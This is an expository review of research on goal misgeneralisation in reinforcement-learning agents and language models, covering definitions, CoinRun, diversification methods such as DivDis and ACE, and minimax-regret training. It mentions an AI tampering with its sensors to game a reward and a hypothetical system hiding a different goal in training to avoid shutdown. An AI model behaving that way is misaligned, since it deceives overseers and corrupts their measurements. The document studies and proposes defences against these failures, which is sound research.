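Shah and colleagues wanted a definition of goal misgeneralisation that covers any learning system, including one that never receives a reward. They call a model *capable* of a task in some setting if engineers can quickly tune it to do the task well there, perhaps with a better prompt or a little extra training. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if the model does the corresponding task well without tuning. Its goal has misgeneralised if, in a new setting, the model is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

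This definition sensibly requires that the system be able to do the right thing, which Langosco and colleagues' definition does not. Its weak point is the word "quickly", and Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional. The definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally.

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that nobody had designed to fail. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know, gaining reward for each correct sphere and losing reward for each wrong one. In training, an expert bot often led the way, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent skilfully followed it around the obstacles and lost more and more reward, although it could observe its past rewards. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck.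 The agent that followed the wrong bot did worse than an agent that does nothing, which usually scores 0 or 1 in this game.

In another game, an agent earns a point for each apple it collects and loses a point whenever a monster catches it. Shields earn nothing, but a monster that hits a shielded agent is destroyed along with the shield. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. The rules were the same, but by destroying the monsters the agent had created a situation it had rarely encountered in training. An agent trained in 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained in 200-step episodes.

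Their language model example uses Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. The prompt contained ten dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of two unknowns in an expression like x + y − 3, then works out the answer. Gopher did well with one unknown or three. With none, as in 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was, even though the prompt included an instruction to give the answer once all the values were known. The definition is broad enough to count a habit of asking at least one question as a "goal", which stretches the word.

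Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to produce misgeneralisation, so the examples show that it happens but not how common it is. The later paper *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that ordinary training permits misgeneralisation under certain conditions.

### Is the reward at fault?

Agents also pursue unintended goals because designers reward the wrong thing, which is called *reward misspecification*. When an agent does well by a flawed score, researchers call the behaviour *specification gaming*. Koch and colleagues distinguish this from misgeneralisation by how the agent scores on the original reward function. An AI that lowers carbon dioxide readings by tampering with the sensors scores highly, because the reward was wrong. The CoinRun agent learned a different goal from a correct reward, so it scores poorly.

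Goal misgeneralisation can be hard to distinguish from faulty feedback in practice. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human preferences, which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps its training had included few harmful requests, and it had learned to be informative whatever the question. But the people rating its answers during training had instructions to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they might have preferred that answer, in which case the feedback was at fault.

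Armstrong regards misgeneralisation and misspecification as variants of one problem, because in both cases the designer has failed to communicate an implicit understanding of the goal to the AI. CoinRun supports this view. Its designers wrote the right reward function, but they trained the agent only on levels where the coin was at the end, so it received the same rewards as it would have if they had wanted it to run to the right.

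The game with the shields is harder to fit into this view. Its training data contained the missing information, since the agent earned points for apples and never for shields. The agent learned to favour shields anyway, because this worked well enough for 25 steps. The remedies also differ. More varied levels with the same reward corrected the CoinRun agent, but more varied training with the same sensor-based reward would give the carbon dioxide AI more opportunities to learn tampering. So even if both failures begin with poor communication, an engineer still needs to know which one has occurred.

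### Does the agent have a goal?

Koch and colleagues rely on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*. On this view, a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps predict what it does. They don't assume that the agent represents the goal internally.

Without some restriction, though, we can find a goal to fit any behaviour. Suppose an agent plays perfectly in training and twitches uselessly everywhere else. Let R′ equal R in training and reward exactly those twitches elsewhere. The agent then satisfies both lines of Armstrong and colleagues' definition, and every loss of capability counts as goal misgeneralisation.

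Langosco and colleagues avoid this by comparing two explanations of the agent's path, τ. Either the path comes from an *agent* heading for some goal, or it comes from a *device* that reacts in a fixed way to whatever is in front of it. Averaging over a list of possible goals gives the path a probability p_agt(τ), and averaging over possible sets of reactions gives it a probability p_dev(τ). If the two explanations start with even odds, the probability that the path came from an agent is

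p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)).

The list of goals is fixed in advance, so nobody can tailor a goal to the path afterwards. The team tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid, where each possible goal was to reach a particular square. In the table's middle columns, a lower number means a better explanation.

| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its training position, policy reaches it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
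| Goal moved, policy goes to the old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, policy wanders | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, policy reaches it | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method separated misgeneralisation from lost capability, but the test was easy because the paths came from scripts the team had written to imitate each outcome, rather than from trained networks. The team also acknowledge that choosing a useful list of goals is generally hard, and that the computation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

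*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no measure of this kind can be objective. Rajcic and Søgaard mainly criticise a related measure, which rates a system as directed at a goal to the extent that optimising for the goal predicts its decisions. They accept that some of its problems, such as how to score a cheese-seeking mouse in a maze without cheese, are technical and easy to fix. Granularity is a deeper difficulty. A mouse running towards some cheese may be after that piece, any cheese at all, or relief from hunger. These goals all predict the same path, and we can always divide them further. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system.

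CoinRun has the same difficulty, because "reach the end", "touch the end wall" and "keep moving right" all fit the agent's behaviour. Further experiments can distinguish between them. When Koch and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, so "keep moving right" predicts its behaviour better than "touch the end wall".

The agent's network has two outputs. The *actor* chooses moves, and the *critic* estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses these estimates to improve the actor. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In a typical run with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. The agent did not stay there or come back, as it would have if the actor had followed the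 critic.

Rajcic and Søgaard's scepticism seems right to the extent that the question "what is this agent's goal?" may have no single answer. But an answer can still be wrong, and the permeable wall ruled one out for the actor.

### Looking inside

Behaviour in training can't always show which goal a system has learned. Shah and colleagues imagine two very capable systems, one that does its task as intended and one that has a different goal but behaves well because it knows that people may shut it down if it doesn't. Both behave identically in training, so telling them apart requires other evidence, such as what happens inside them.

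Internal evidence can also mislead if researchers collect it only under training conditions. When jbkjr and Langosco applied existing tools to a CoinRun agent, its critic appeared to assign value to the coin in ordinary levels, but generally didn't once the coin was moved. Jacob Hilton commented that the altered levels also came from a slightly different version of the game, so the agent was further from its training conditions than the team may have realised.

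Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined in more detail one of the original team's maze agents, which had trained with the cheese somewhere in a five-by-five block at the top right. They gave it about 5,000 mazes with a junction where one branch led to the cheese and the other to the corner. It reached the cheese in about 71% of them, so it doesn't simply go to the corner. A simple statistical model correctly predicted its choice 82.4% of the time from two measures of the distance between the junction and the cheese and one of the distance between the cheese and the corner. The agent behaved as if it had at least two goals, with the layout of the maze determining which one it pursued.

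Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that tracked the cheese, out of 128 in a layer halfway through the network. Each channel is a grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. They replaced the contents of these 11 channels with those from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else. This changed the agent's most likely move at the junction in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the replacement came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. Raising one of the layer's 32,768 numbers often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze. Moving the real cheese steered the agent more effectively, so the network probably has other cheese-tracking parts that they didn't find.

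Brown and Young approached the question from outside the network. They trained each agent to reach one object, or one and then another, and watched it choose between pairs of objects in 276 combinations. For each agent, they gave every object a score s and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

Under this model, an agent that chooses A over B at odds of 3 to 1, and B over C at 2 to 1, must choose A over C at 6 to 1. Training had not required such consistency, yet scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Values learned in the first stage also persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked, so an agent's latest reward function is not enough to fully predict what it will pursue.

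*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports behavioural tests of the language model GPT-OSS-20B and an examination of its internal representations. The model had to find its way across grids written as text. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. This resembles the hoarding in keys-and-chests, although the model still nearly always reached its destination.

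The researchers then trained *probes*, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the model's position and destination, along with several of its planned moves. The model's actions broadly fitted the map. After the model reasoned about the problem, its internal activity contained less information about the surroundings and more about its next move.

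A probe can show that a model keeps track of a location, but not that it is trying to get there. Rajcic and Søgaard raise a related worry about probes meant to detect goal-directedness itself, which is that researchers must first pick examples of goal-directed systems to train one, and this requires the judgement the probe was supposed to replace. Mini and colleagues' edits are stronger evidence than a probe's output, because changing the internal signal changed where the agent went. Their results also make it harder to say that a trained agent has a single goal, since this one had learned to seek both the cheese and the corner.

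## Generating several candidate goals and choosing between them

Ordinary training produces one rule, even when a huge number of rules fit the data equally well. Engineers could instead have a system produce several candidates and look at where they disagree before deciding which one people meant. Researchers call producing the candidates *diversification*. Each candidate has to fit the labelled examples, and the training has to keep the candidates different.

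Training the same network many times is not enough to generate different candidate goals. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) made collages of four small pictures, any one of which was enough to work out the label. One was a handwritten digit, by far the easiest of the four to learn. They trained 32 networks from different random starting points and tested them on collages in which only one picture still matched the label. All 32 had learned to use only the digit. They scored 99.7% when the digit was the informative picture and about 50%, the same as guessing, when it wasn't.

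Teney and colleagues therefore added a penalty for similarity. A network's *gradient* with respect to its input measures how much the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly, so it indicates which parts the network relies on. For each pair of networks g_i and g_j and each training example h, the penalty is proportional to

∇g_i(h) · ∇g_j(h),

which is large when both networks are sensitive to the same parts in the same way. With 96 networks, the best one for each picture scored 95.8% on the digit and 84.7%, 71.7% and 61.7% on the other three. Networks trained on collages with only one informative picture did somewhat better, at 99.7%, 89.7%, 77.4% and 68.7%, so the penalty recovered most of what there was to learn. It can't tell anyone which network to use. Nothing in the training data favours one picture over another, and Teney and colleagues leave the choice to a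 separate step that needs outside information.

### Diversify, then disambiguate

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, add a set of unlabelled examples from the setting where people will use the system. For the wolves and foxes, these would be new photographs that include some wolves on grass and foxes on snow, with nobody having recorded which is which. Their method, DivDis, trains one network with a shared body and several *heads*, each of which gives its own label. Training minimises

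Σ L_xent(f_i) + λ₁ Σ L_MI(f_i, f_j) + λ₂ Σ L_reg(f_i),

where f_i is the i-th head, the middle sum runs over pairs of heads, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the last two parts.

L_xent is the usual penalty for wrong answers on the labelled photographs. It keeps every head consistent with what people have already said.

L_MI is the *mutual information* between two heads' answers on the unlabelled photographs, which measures how much knowing one head's answer helps predict the other's. Suppose there are 100 unlabelled photographs, 25 of each combination of animal and ground. If both heads classify by the ground, one answer determines the other, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If one head classifies by the animal and the other by the ground, they agree on 50 photographs and disagree on 50. Knowing one answer then doesn't help predict the other, and the mutual information is 0.

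Rewarding the heads for disagreeing as often as possible would allow a head to use the ground and give the opposite answer each time, without learning anything new. Penalising mutual information prevents this, because an exact opposite is as predictable as an exact copy and receives the same 1-bit penalty.

A head that answers "wolf" to every unlabelled photograph has zero mutual information with any other head. L_reg discourages this trivial solution by penalising a head whose overall proportion of wolves and foxes differs from the proportion the engineers expect, which may be the one in the labelled set.

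Once the heads differ, DivDis sorts the unlabelled photographs by how strongly the heads disagree, and a person labels the few at the top. DivDis keeps the head that gets most of them right. The engineers could instead label photographs at random, but this takes more labels because the heads will agree on many of them. They could also skip the new labels and check which part of a training image each head uses. In a test that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, one head relied mainly on the digit and the other on the vehicle, so anyone who knew the task was about vehicles could choose between them. One new label was also enough to choose the right head in this test.

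The gains are large when the misleading correlation has no exceptions. In one version of Waterbirds, a standard test, every labelled water bird is on a water background and every labelled land bird is on a land background. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. DivDis scored 82.4%, against 34.8% for two networks trained independently and 33.4% for their own implementation of Teney and colleagues' method. Using extra labels to choose the better of the two independent networks raised the score only to 36.0%, because neither network was a good candidate.

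### The unlabelled data decide which features separate

In the AXRP interview, Armstrong described a task of telling apart two kinds of image, a zero above a zero and a one above a one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But the upper left curve of the top zero would also distinguish the images, as would hundreds of other fragments. The labelled images give no reason to group these fragments into digits.

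Unlabelled images can show which candidate goals are useful. If many show a zero above a one or a one above a zero, the fragments of each digit stay together while the two digits separate, so "top digit" and "bottom digit" become the useful candidates. If the new images instead join the left half of a zero to the right half of a one, the useful candidates are different. Armstrong said this insight came from the image experiments and had not been part of the theory.

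Generating candidates from unlabelled data also partly answers which extrapolations count as natural. If a system considers only the distinctions that appear in the new data, it doesn't have to consider every grue-like rule. But the candidates then depend on which unlabelled data the engineers happen to collect.

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found that this dependence is severe. They compared DivDis with D-BAT, a method from Pagliardini and colleagues that trains networks one after another and rewards each new one for contradicting the earlier ones on the unlabelled data. D-BAT worked best when the misleading feature pointed to the wrong label in every unlabelled image, and DivDis when it did so in half of them. Away from these proportions, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points.

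DivDis works best with an even split because it penalises mutual information between its heads. Suppose only 10 of the 100 unlabelled photographs show a wolf on grass or a fox on snow. The animal head and the ground head then agree on the other 90, and their mutual information is about 0.53 bits. DivDis can lower this penalty by making the heads disagree on 50 photographs, but 40 of these would be ordinary ones, and at least one head would be wrong on each. D-BAT instead has trouble with an evenly split set, because its reward for contradiction pushes the second network towards the exact opposite of the first.

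The choice of network matters too. The second-best combination of architecture and earlier training scored up to 20 points lower than the best, and the best combination for one dataset was not the best for another. In one experiment with D-BAT, a simple network scored 89.2% and a more elaborate one 56.7%. When Benoit and colleagues changed only the unlabelled images, the simple network's score fell to 55.4% and the elaborate one's rose to 77.0%.

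Benoit and colleagues tried generating up to five candidates with networks that had come second, and it made no meaningful difference. They also proved that a set of candidates can be as diverse as these methods require without any candidate doing better than guessing. The wolf and fox table at the start shows the smallest case. Three of its four rules are wrong, and any two of those three agree on at most one of the two unseen combinations, so they count as diverse. Yet none of them labels more than one unseen combination correctly. So when diversification succeeds, it is partly because the network is already biased towards the kinds of features that people care about.

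### Smiling faces marked "SAD"

Aligned AI built its own test for this problem. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes a set of photographs called HappyFaces, in which every labelled smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written across it and every labelled unsmiling face has the word "SAD". A typical network learns to read the word, because the word is more prominent than the expression. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the designers wanted, since they could have been building a system to read text.

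The algorithm must therefore produce two classifiers, one for the word and one for the expression. It gets the labelled photographs and an unlabelled set in which some faces contradict their words. The *mix rate* is the proportion of unlabelled photographs with such a contradiction. A low mix rate makes the task harder, and Aligned AI eventually wants an algorithm that needs only one contradictory image.

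An unpublished method from the company reached 92.5% accuracy at a mix rate of 10% and averaged 90.3% over mix rates from 0 to 30%. These scores are less impressive than they look, because 75% is easy to reach. For example, two classifiers that both read the word would get 100% on the words and 50% on the expressions, an average of 75%. The method still did much better than that in the range of mix rates where DivDis is weak.

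One commenter thought that the benchmark tested something more familiar than goal misgeneralisation, since an algorithm could sort the unlabelled photographs into four clusters, use the labelled ones to identify two of them, and try both ways of assigning the other two. Another asked how to stop contestants from cropping the photographs, since the top half contains the face and the bottom half the word. Aligned AI answered that it would ask them not to, because cropping relies on already knowing what the features are. The first commenter agreed that cropping would be cheating in a benchmark, but would want a company selling a safety product to build in this kind of knowledge. That is a reasonable demand. Aligned AI replied that the method was meant to help engineers who have such knowledge, by alerting them when features stop occurring together in a deployed system.

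In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman based a demonstration on an old and probably untrue story about a tank detector that had learned to detect the weather. They trained a classifier on bright pictures of tanks and dark pictures of empty forests, and it learned to detect brightness. Their algorithm then used unlabelled pictures to find a second classifier. The two images on which the classifiers disagreed most were enough to show that one relied on brightness and the other on tanks. A reader who asked how the algorithm worked was told that a paper was coming.

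### ACE in CoinRun

The company named its method ACE, for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, and in 2023 applied it to CoinRun, the game in which agents learn to run right instead of seeking the coin. Armstrong and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to use diversification in reinforcement learning. An agent's candidates have to be reward functions, which it can then learn to maximise, rather than rules for labelling images like a classifier's.

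The agent first trained as usual, with the coin always at the right-hand end. This training gave ACE examples of situations that earned a reward and situations that didn't. Each example consisted of the last two images, which together showed how the character was moving, and a grey bar that encoded the agent's action.

The agent then explored 50 new levels with the coin in random places. It moved mainly to the right, saved the images from the first 50 time-steps of each level and received no reward. ACE compared these images with the earlier examples and produced two reward functions, R₀ and R₁. Both fitted the rewards from training, but R₀ corresponded to reaching the end and R₁ to getting the coin.

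Next, a person could look at two images, one that scored highly under R₀ and one that scored highly under R₁, and pick the one that deserved a reward. This single bit of information has more effect than a label for one image would, because it determines which reward function the agent should use everywhere. Finally, the agent trained for another 100,000 time-steps in the new kind of level, using R₁'s estimates in place of real rewards.

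One bit is enough only because there are two candidates. With ten yes-or-no features, 2^1,022 rules fit the wolf and fox photographs, and a person would need to answer at least 1,022 yes-or-no questions to be sure of identifying one. Most of the narrowing therefore happens before anyone asks the question. Armstrong acknowledged in the AXRP interview that settling on two candidates is a human judgement about which features matter.

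Armstrong and colleagues also tested a cautious version of ACE, which they call "prudent". It maximised the average of R₀ and R₁ without getting an answer from a person. The table shows how often each agent got the coin in 50,000 test levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Margin over the script |
|---|---|---|
| Script that always moves or jumps right | 55.50% | – |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
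| Cautious ACE | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE with one bit of feedback | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

The paper, subtitled "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", reports a more than four-fold improvement over the standard agent. This figure is the ratio of the two agents' margins over the script, 16.20 to 3.63. Subtracting the script's score makes sense because it removes the coins an agent would hit by accident. But a ratio with such a small denominator is easily misread. If the standard agent had beaten the script by only one point, the same ACE agent would have shown a sixteen-fold improvement. ACE got about 21% more coins than the standard agent, and it still missed the coin in 28.3% of levels.

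It isn't clear how many of those misses were due to the wrong goal, because some levels may be so dangerous that even an agent that sought only the coin would often die. The comparison doesn't include an agent trained on the real reward in the new levels, which would have shown how high a score was possible.

ACE also gets additional training in the new levels, which the standard agent does not. This practice probably explains little of the gain, because it lasts only 100,000 steps, compared with 200 million in the original training, and the monsters and lava are the same as before. The team could have checked this by training the standard agent for another 100,000 steps on R₀.

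The agents' behaviour is better evidence that the goal itself changed. In one level, both agents jumped over the coin on their way to the right-hand wall. The standard agent then kept jumping against the wall, while the ACE agent went back for the coin. In another, the coin lay close to some monsters, and the ACE agent went straight to it while the standard agent stayed on the left. These are selected levels, but an agent whose only goal was to go right would have no reason to turn back.

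The abstract also states that ACE uses no new reward information in the new environment. This is true of the cautious agent but harder to accept for the best agent, because the person's answer is information about which reward is correct. It is very little information, though, for a gain of six points over the cautious version.

"Solving" is therefore too strong a word, even for this one game. The experiment did show that a system can recover the intended goal as a candidate from data that contain no rewards for it, and then pursue that goal. This was an advance on agents that never notice the ambiguity.

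### The published version

Outsiders couldn't check much of this in 2023, because ACE was proprietary and the paper didn't explain how ACE generated its candidates. Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough*, reported that a patent was pending and that Armstrong had seen good progress with half as many example levels. Kahn sensibly added the condition that the achievement hold up in real-world testing. The agent in the paper relied on a person's answer to choose between its two candidates, since both were compatible with the unrewarded levels. Kahn instead describes ACE as testing its candidates against the new data until one fits, which can't decide between them when the new data are unrewarded levels.

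Two years later, *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) presented a version of the method. Engineers first set a lower bound on the mix rate, such as 10%. From each batch of unlabelled examples, ACE selects up to that proportion, choosing those on which its two classifiers come closest to giving conflicting answers. It trains the classifiers to disagree confidently about those examples and leaves the rest alone. Unlike DivDis, ACE doesn't need to make the classifiers disagree about ordinary wolves on snow.

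Daniels and colleagues tested it on the original Waterbirds images, where a few labelled birds do appear on the wrong background. Each method had to produce one classifier for the bird and another for the background.

| Method | Bird, average | Background, average | Bird, worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
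| ACE, lower bound 10% | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE, lower bound 50% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

With the higher bound, ACE was about as good as DivDis at recognising birds and much better at finding the second feature. With the lower bound, its accuracy on the worst combination fell by 17 points. Engineers who don't know the mix rate could try several bounds and keep the highest one that doesn't noticeably worsen the fit on held-out data. This worked fairly well, but Daniels and colleagues admit they chose their cut-off knowing the right answers.

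They also applied ACE to *measurement tampering*, in which an AI interferes with its own sensors. The labelled data are cases where the measurements are known to be accurate, and the unlabelled data include cases where every measurement looks good but the outcome is bad. One classifier should learn to predict the measurements and the other the real outcome. In these tests the AI never tampers when the outcome is good, so if the classifiers disagree, the outcome must be bad. This means nobody has to identify which classifier is which.

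The score was the probability that a classifier ranks a random real success above a random fake one. In one of two tests, ACE came within one percentage point of the best method, which looks for traces of tampering and scored 98.5%. In the other test, ACE beat the simpler methods but not the one that looks for tampering. ACE did not use the fact that there were several measurements, so it might still work against an AI capable enough never to leave behind a half-finished attempt at tampering. These results are encouraging for the carbon dioxide example, where more data with the same sensor-based reward would not have helped. But ACE needs some cases where people can trust the sensors.

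The two classifiers may still disagree for irrelevant reasons, because as long as both fit the labelled data, one can use an unrelated feature to produce the required disagreements. All these tests used image or text classifiers, and several of the researchers had worked on the 2023 paper, so Aligned AI's own experiment is still the only evidence for the coin rates.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) uses the same altered version of CoinRun to study another kind of feedback. Its agents ask for help whenever a measure of their uncertainty passes a threshold, rather than constructing candidate goals. The researchers compare the reward with the percentage of time-steps on which the agents asked. Such an agent may need help again in every level, whereas one good answer about the goal would cover every level. But it doesn't need anyone to find the right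 pair of candidate goals first.

### Acting on several goals at once

Armstrong regards asking a person as a stopgap for present systems, and thinks generating a good candidate goal is the harder problem. When nobody can answer, a system can try to perform reasonably well on all its candidate goals, as the cautious ACE agent did. That agent collected fewer coins than the agent with feedback, but more than the agent that had silently settled on the wrong goal.

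A plain average can still favour a policy that does well by one candidate goal and badly by another. Suppose one policy scores 19 by the first candidate and 1 by the second, while another scores 8 by both. The averages are 10 and 8, so the lopsided policy wins. Armstrong suggests taking the logarithm of each score before adding, which builds in diminishing returns. The totals are then about 2.9 and 4.2, so the balanced policy wins. Taking logarithms also stops the choice of units from affecting the ranking. If someone multiplies every score for one candidate by 1,000, that candidate dominates a plain average, but the sum of logarithms rises by the same amount for every policy, so their order doesn't change.

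Armstrong thinks that people's values often combine well in this way. Hardly anyone could say how many lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but most answers people might give lead to a world with both art and living people. Even a goal of making paperclips could be combined with human flourishing, but a goal of creating extreme suffering could not, because satisfying either one works against the other.

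Daniel Filan's blockchain example shows how easily such opposites arise. Once the preference for a high bank balance has reversed in one candidate but not in the other, no outcome is good under both. With equal weights, the two candidates average to zero, and the system no longer favours any balance over another. Taking logarithms of the scores doesn't help, because the reversed goal gives negative scores, which have no real logarithm.

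Armstrong replied that the cautious combination was a placeholder rather than a full method, and that it fails for strictly opposed values. But there should be evidence of a real reversal before it happens. Someone who intended to want less money after a certain date might have said so, or made plans to give it away. Without such evidence, Armstrong would ignore the possibility of a reversal, just as we ignore the possibility that emeralds will turn out to be grue.

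In an average, ignoring the reversal means giving it little or no weight. If the ordinary candidate has 90% of the weight and the reversal 10%, the average is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the system behaves almost normally. But the system needs a reason to give reversals so little weight.

Filan asked how anyone would write that reason into a program. Armstrong proposed scoring each candidate on several criteria, including its simplicity, its agreement with people's meta-preferences and whether it reverses without cause, and then looking for the best overall score. A programmer might have to add the rule against reversals by hand. Armstrong didn't see this as a defect and compared it to filtering clickbait, which by definition is bad for the people whose attention it attracts. A programmer who treats list-style headlines as a sign of clickbait has put a value judgement into the code, perhaps without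 noticing. The comparison is fair, and hand-written rules make the method more practical, since engineers can test whether they improve the results. But averaging can't replace knowledge of what people want, because somebody has to use that knowledge to decide which candidates deserve any weight.

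## Training conditions that expose a wrong goal

Besides using candidate goals to resolve an ambiguity left by training, engineers can change the training itself so that an agent pursuing a proxy goal loses reward before deployment. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a few per cent of the levels greatly reduces the problem, but someone has to notice that the coin's position matters. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues propose using a second program to search automatically for levels that expose a proxy goal. Their running example is a mouse looking for cheese in a maze where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" is a good proxy for "go to the cheese".

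### Distinguishing levels and regret

In a *distinguishing situation*, pursuing the proxy goal gives a clearly worse result as measured by the intended goal. To define this exactly for games, let V^R(π; θ) be the expected total reward of policy π in level θ under the intended goal R, scaled from 0 to 1. A level is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal R′ scores more than C below the highest possible V^R. It is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for R′ is also optimal for R.

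A level with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, because the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese. If the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse can sit in the corner until time runs out, which is optimal for the proxy goal but earns no reward under the intended one. Another mouse might visit the corner and then fetch the cheese. That policy is also optimal for the proxy but loses much less of the intended reward, which is why the definition requires only one bad policy.

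In a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*, a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. The shift is worrying when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

*Expected regret* is how far a policy falls short of the best policy for a level:

G^R(π; θ) = max_π′ V^R(π′; θ) − V^R(π; θ).

A mouse that earns 0.1 where it could have earned 0.9 has a regret of 0.8. If walls surround the cheese, every policy earns 0 and has a regret of 0.

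Ordinary training looks for the policy with the highest average return, max_π V^R(π; Λ_train), where Λ_train is the distribution of training levels. *Minimax expected regret* instead means finding the policy with the lowest worst-case regret,

min_π max_Λ G^R(π; Λ),

where Λ can be any distribution over the available levels. We can think of this as a game between the agent and an *adversary*, a program that keeps choosing the levels where the agent's regret is highest.

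### Two theorems

Real training never finds exactly the best policy, so both theorems allow it to miss its objective by a small amount ε.

The first theorem concerns average return. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and satisfies

V^R(π; Λ_train) ≥ max_π′ V^R(π′; Λ_train) − ε, but

V^R(π; Λ_deploy) < max_π′ V^R(π′; Λ_deploy) − βC.

The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere and, in each distinguishing level, does so in a way that scores badly on the intended goal. This policy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance. In deployment it loses more than C in a share β of the levels.

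Suppose that 0.5% of training levels and 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing, that training tolerates a shortfall of 1%, and that the proxy-seeking policy loses at least 0.8 in each distinguishing deployment level. Its average loss in training is at most 0.005 × 1 = 0.005, which is below the tolerated 0.01, so it passes. In deployment its average loss is at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

The second theorem concerns worst-case regret. Every policy π that comes within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret satisfies

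V^R(π; Λ_deploy) ≥ max_π′ V^R(π′; Λ_deploy) − ε.

The proof assumes that the agent can see which level it is in. One policy can then be optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε on any distribution of levels, including the deployment distribution. In the example, the shortfall in deployment is at most 0.01. The proxy-seeking policy would fail this kind of training, because the adversary could show it only distinguishing levels, where its regret is at least 0.8.

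Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a converse, that any policy within ε of the best on every possible distribution of levels approximately minimises worst-case regret.

The two theorems differ slightly less than they appear to. The first shows that a bad policy can pass ordinary training, not that training will produce it. Ordinary training would also exclude the policy in the example if the tolerance were below 0.004, because the policy loses at least 0.005 × 0.8 = 0.004 on average. The second theorem assumes that training gets within 0.01 of the best possible result in the worst case, which is much harder than doing so on average. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) ties the usual guarantee for such training to a Nash equilibrium, where neither the agent nor the adversary could gain by changing strategy alone. An actual training run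 may never reach that equilibrium.

The guarantee also weakens if the agent can't see everything. If two levels look identical, but the cheese is behind the left door in one and the right door in the other, the best an agent with one chance to choose can do is guess, which gives a regret of 0.5. Because the worst-case regret can't go below 0.5, training gives the agent no incentive to reduce its regret below 0.5 in other levels, even those where nothing is hidden.

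### How rare the levels can be

The researchers tested the idea in three games, all played in mazes of 13 by 13 squares. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, and the proxy goal was to reach the dish. The third was a version of keys-and-chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing levels. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%.

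The experiments compared three training methods. *Domain randomisation*, the ordinary method, draws levels at random from a fixed distribution. *Robust prioritised level replay* (PLR) estimates the agent's regret on randomly drawn levels, stores the levels with the highest regret and trains on those. ACCEL also makes small random changes to stored levels, such as moving a wall, and keeps the new versions if their regret is high. In the main experiments, these edits couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, but they could produce more distinguishing levels from any that ACCEL had already found.

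Both regret-based methods require a value for the best possible return in each level. The researchers tried calculating it exactly, which in keys-and-chests meant checking 21,600 collection orders per level, and estimating it roughly as the highest return the agent had achieved in that level.

| Game | Share at which ordinary training succeeded | Lowest share at which ACCEL with exact regret succeeded |
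|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | about 10% | 0.001% |
| Cheese on a dish | about 1% | 0.001% |
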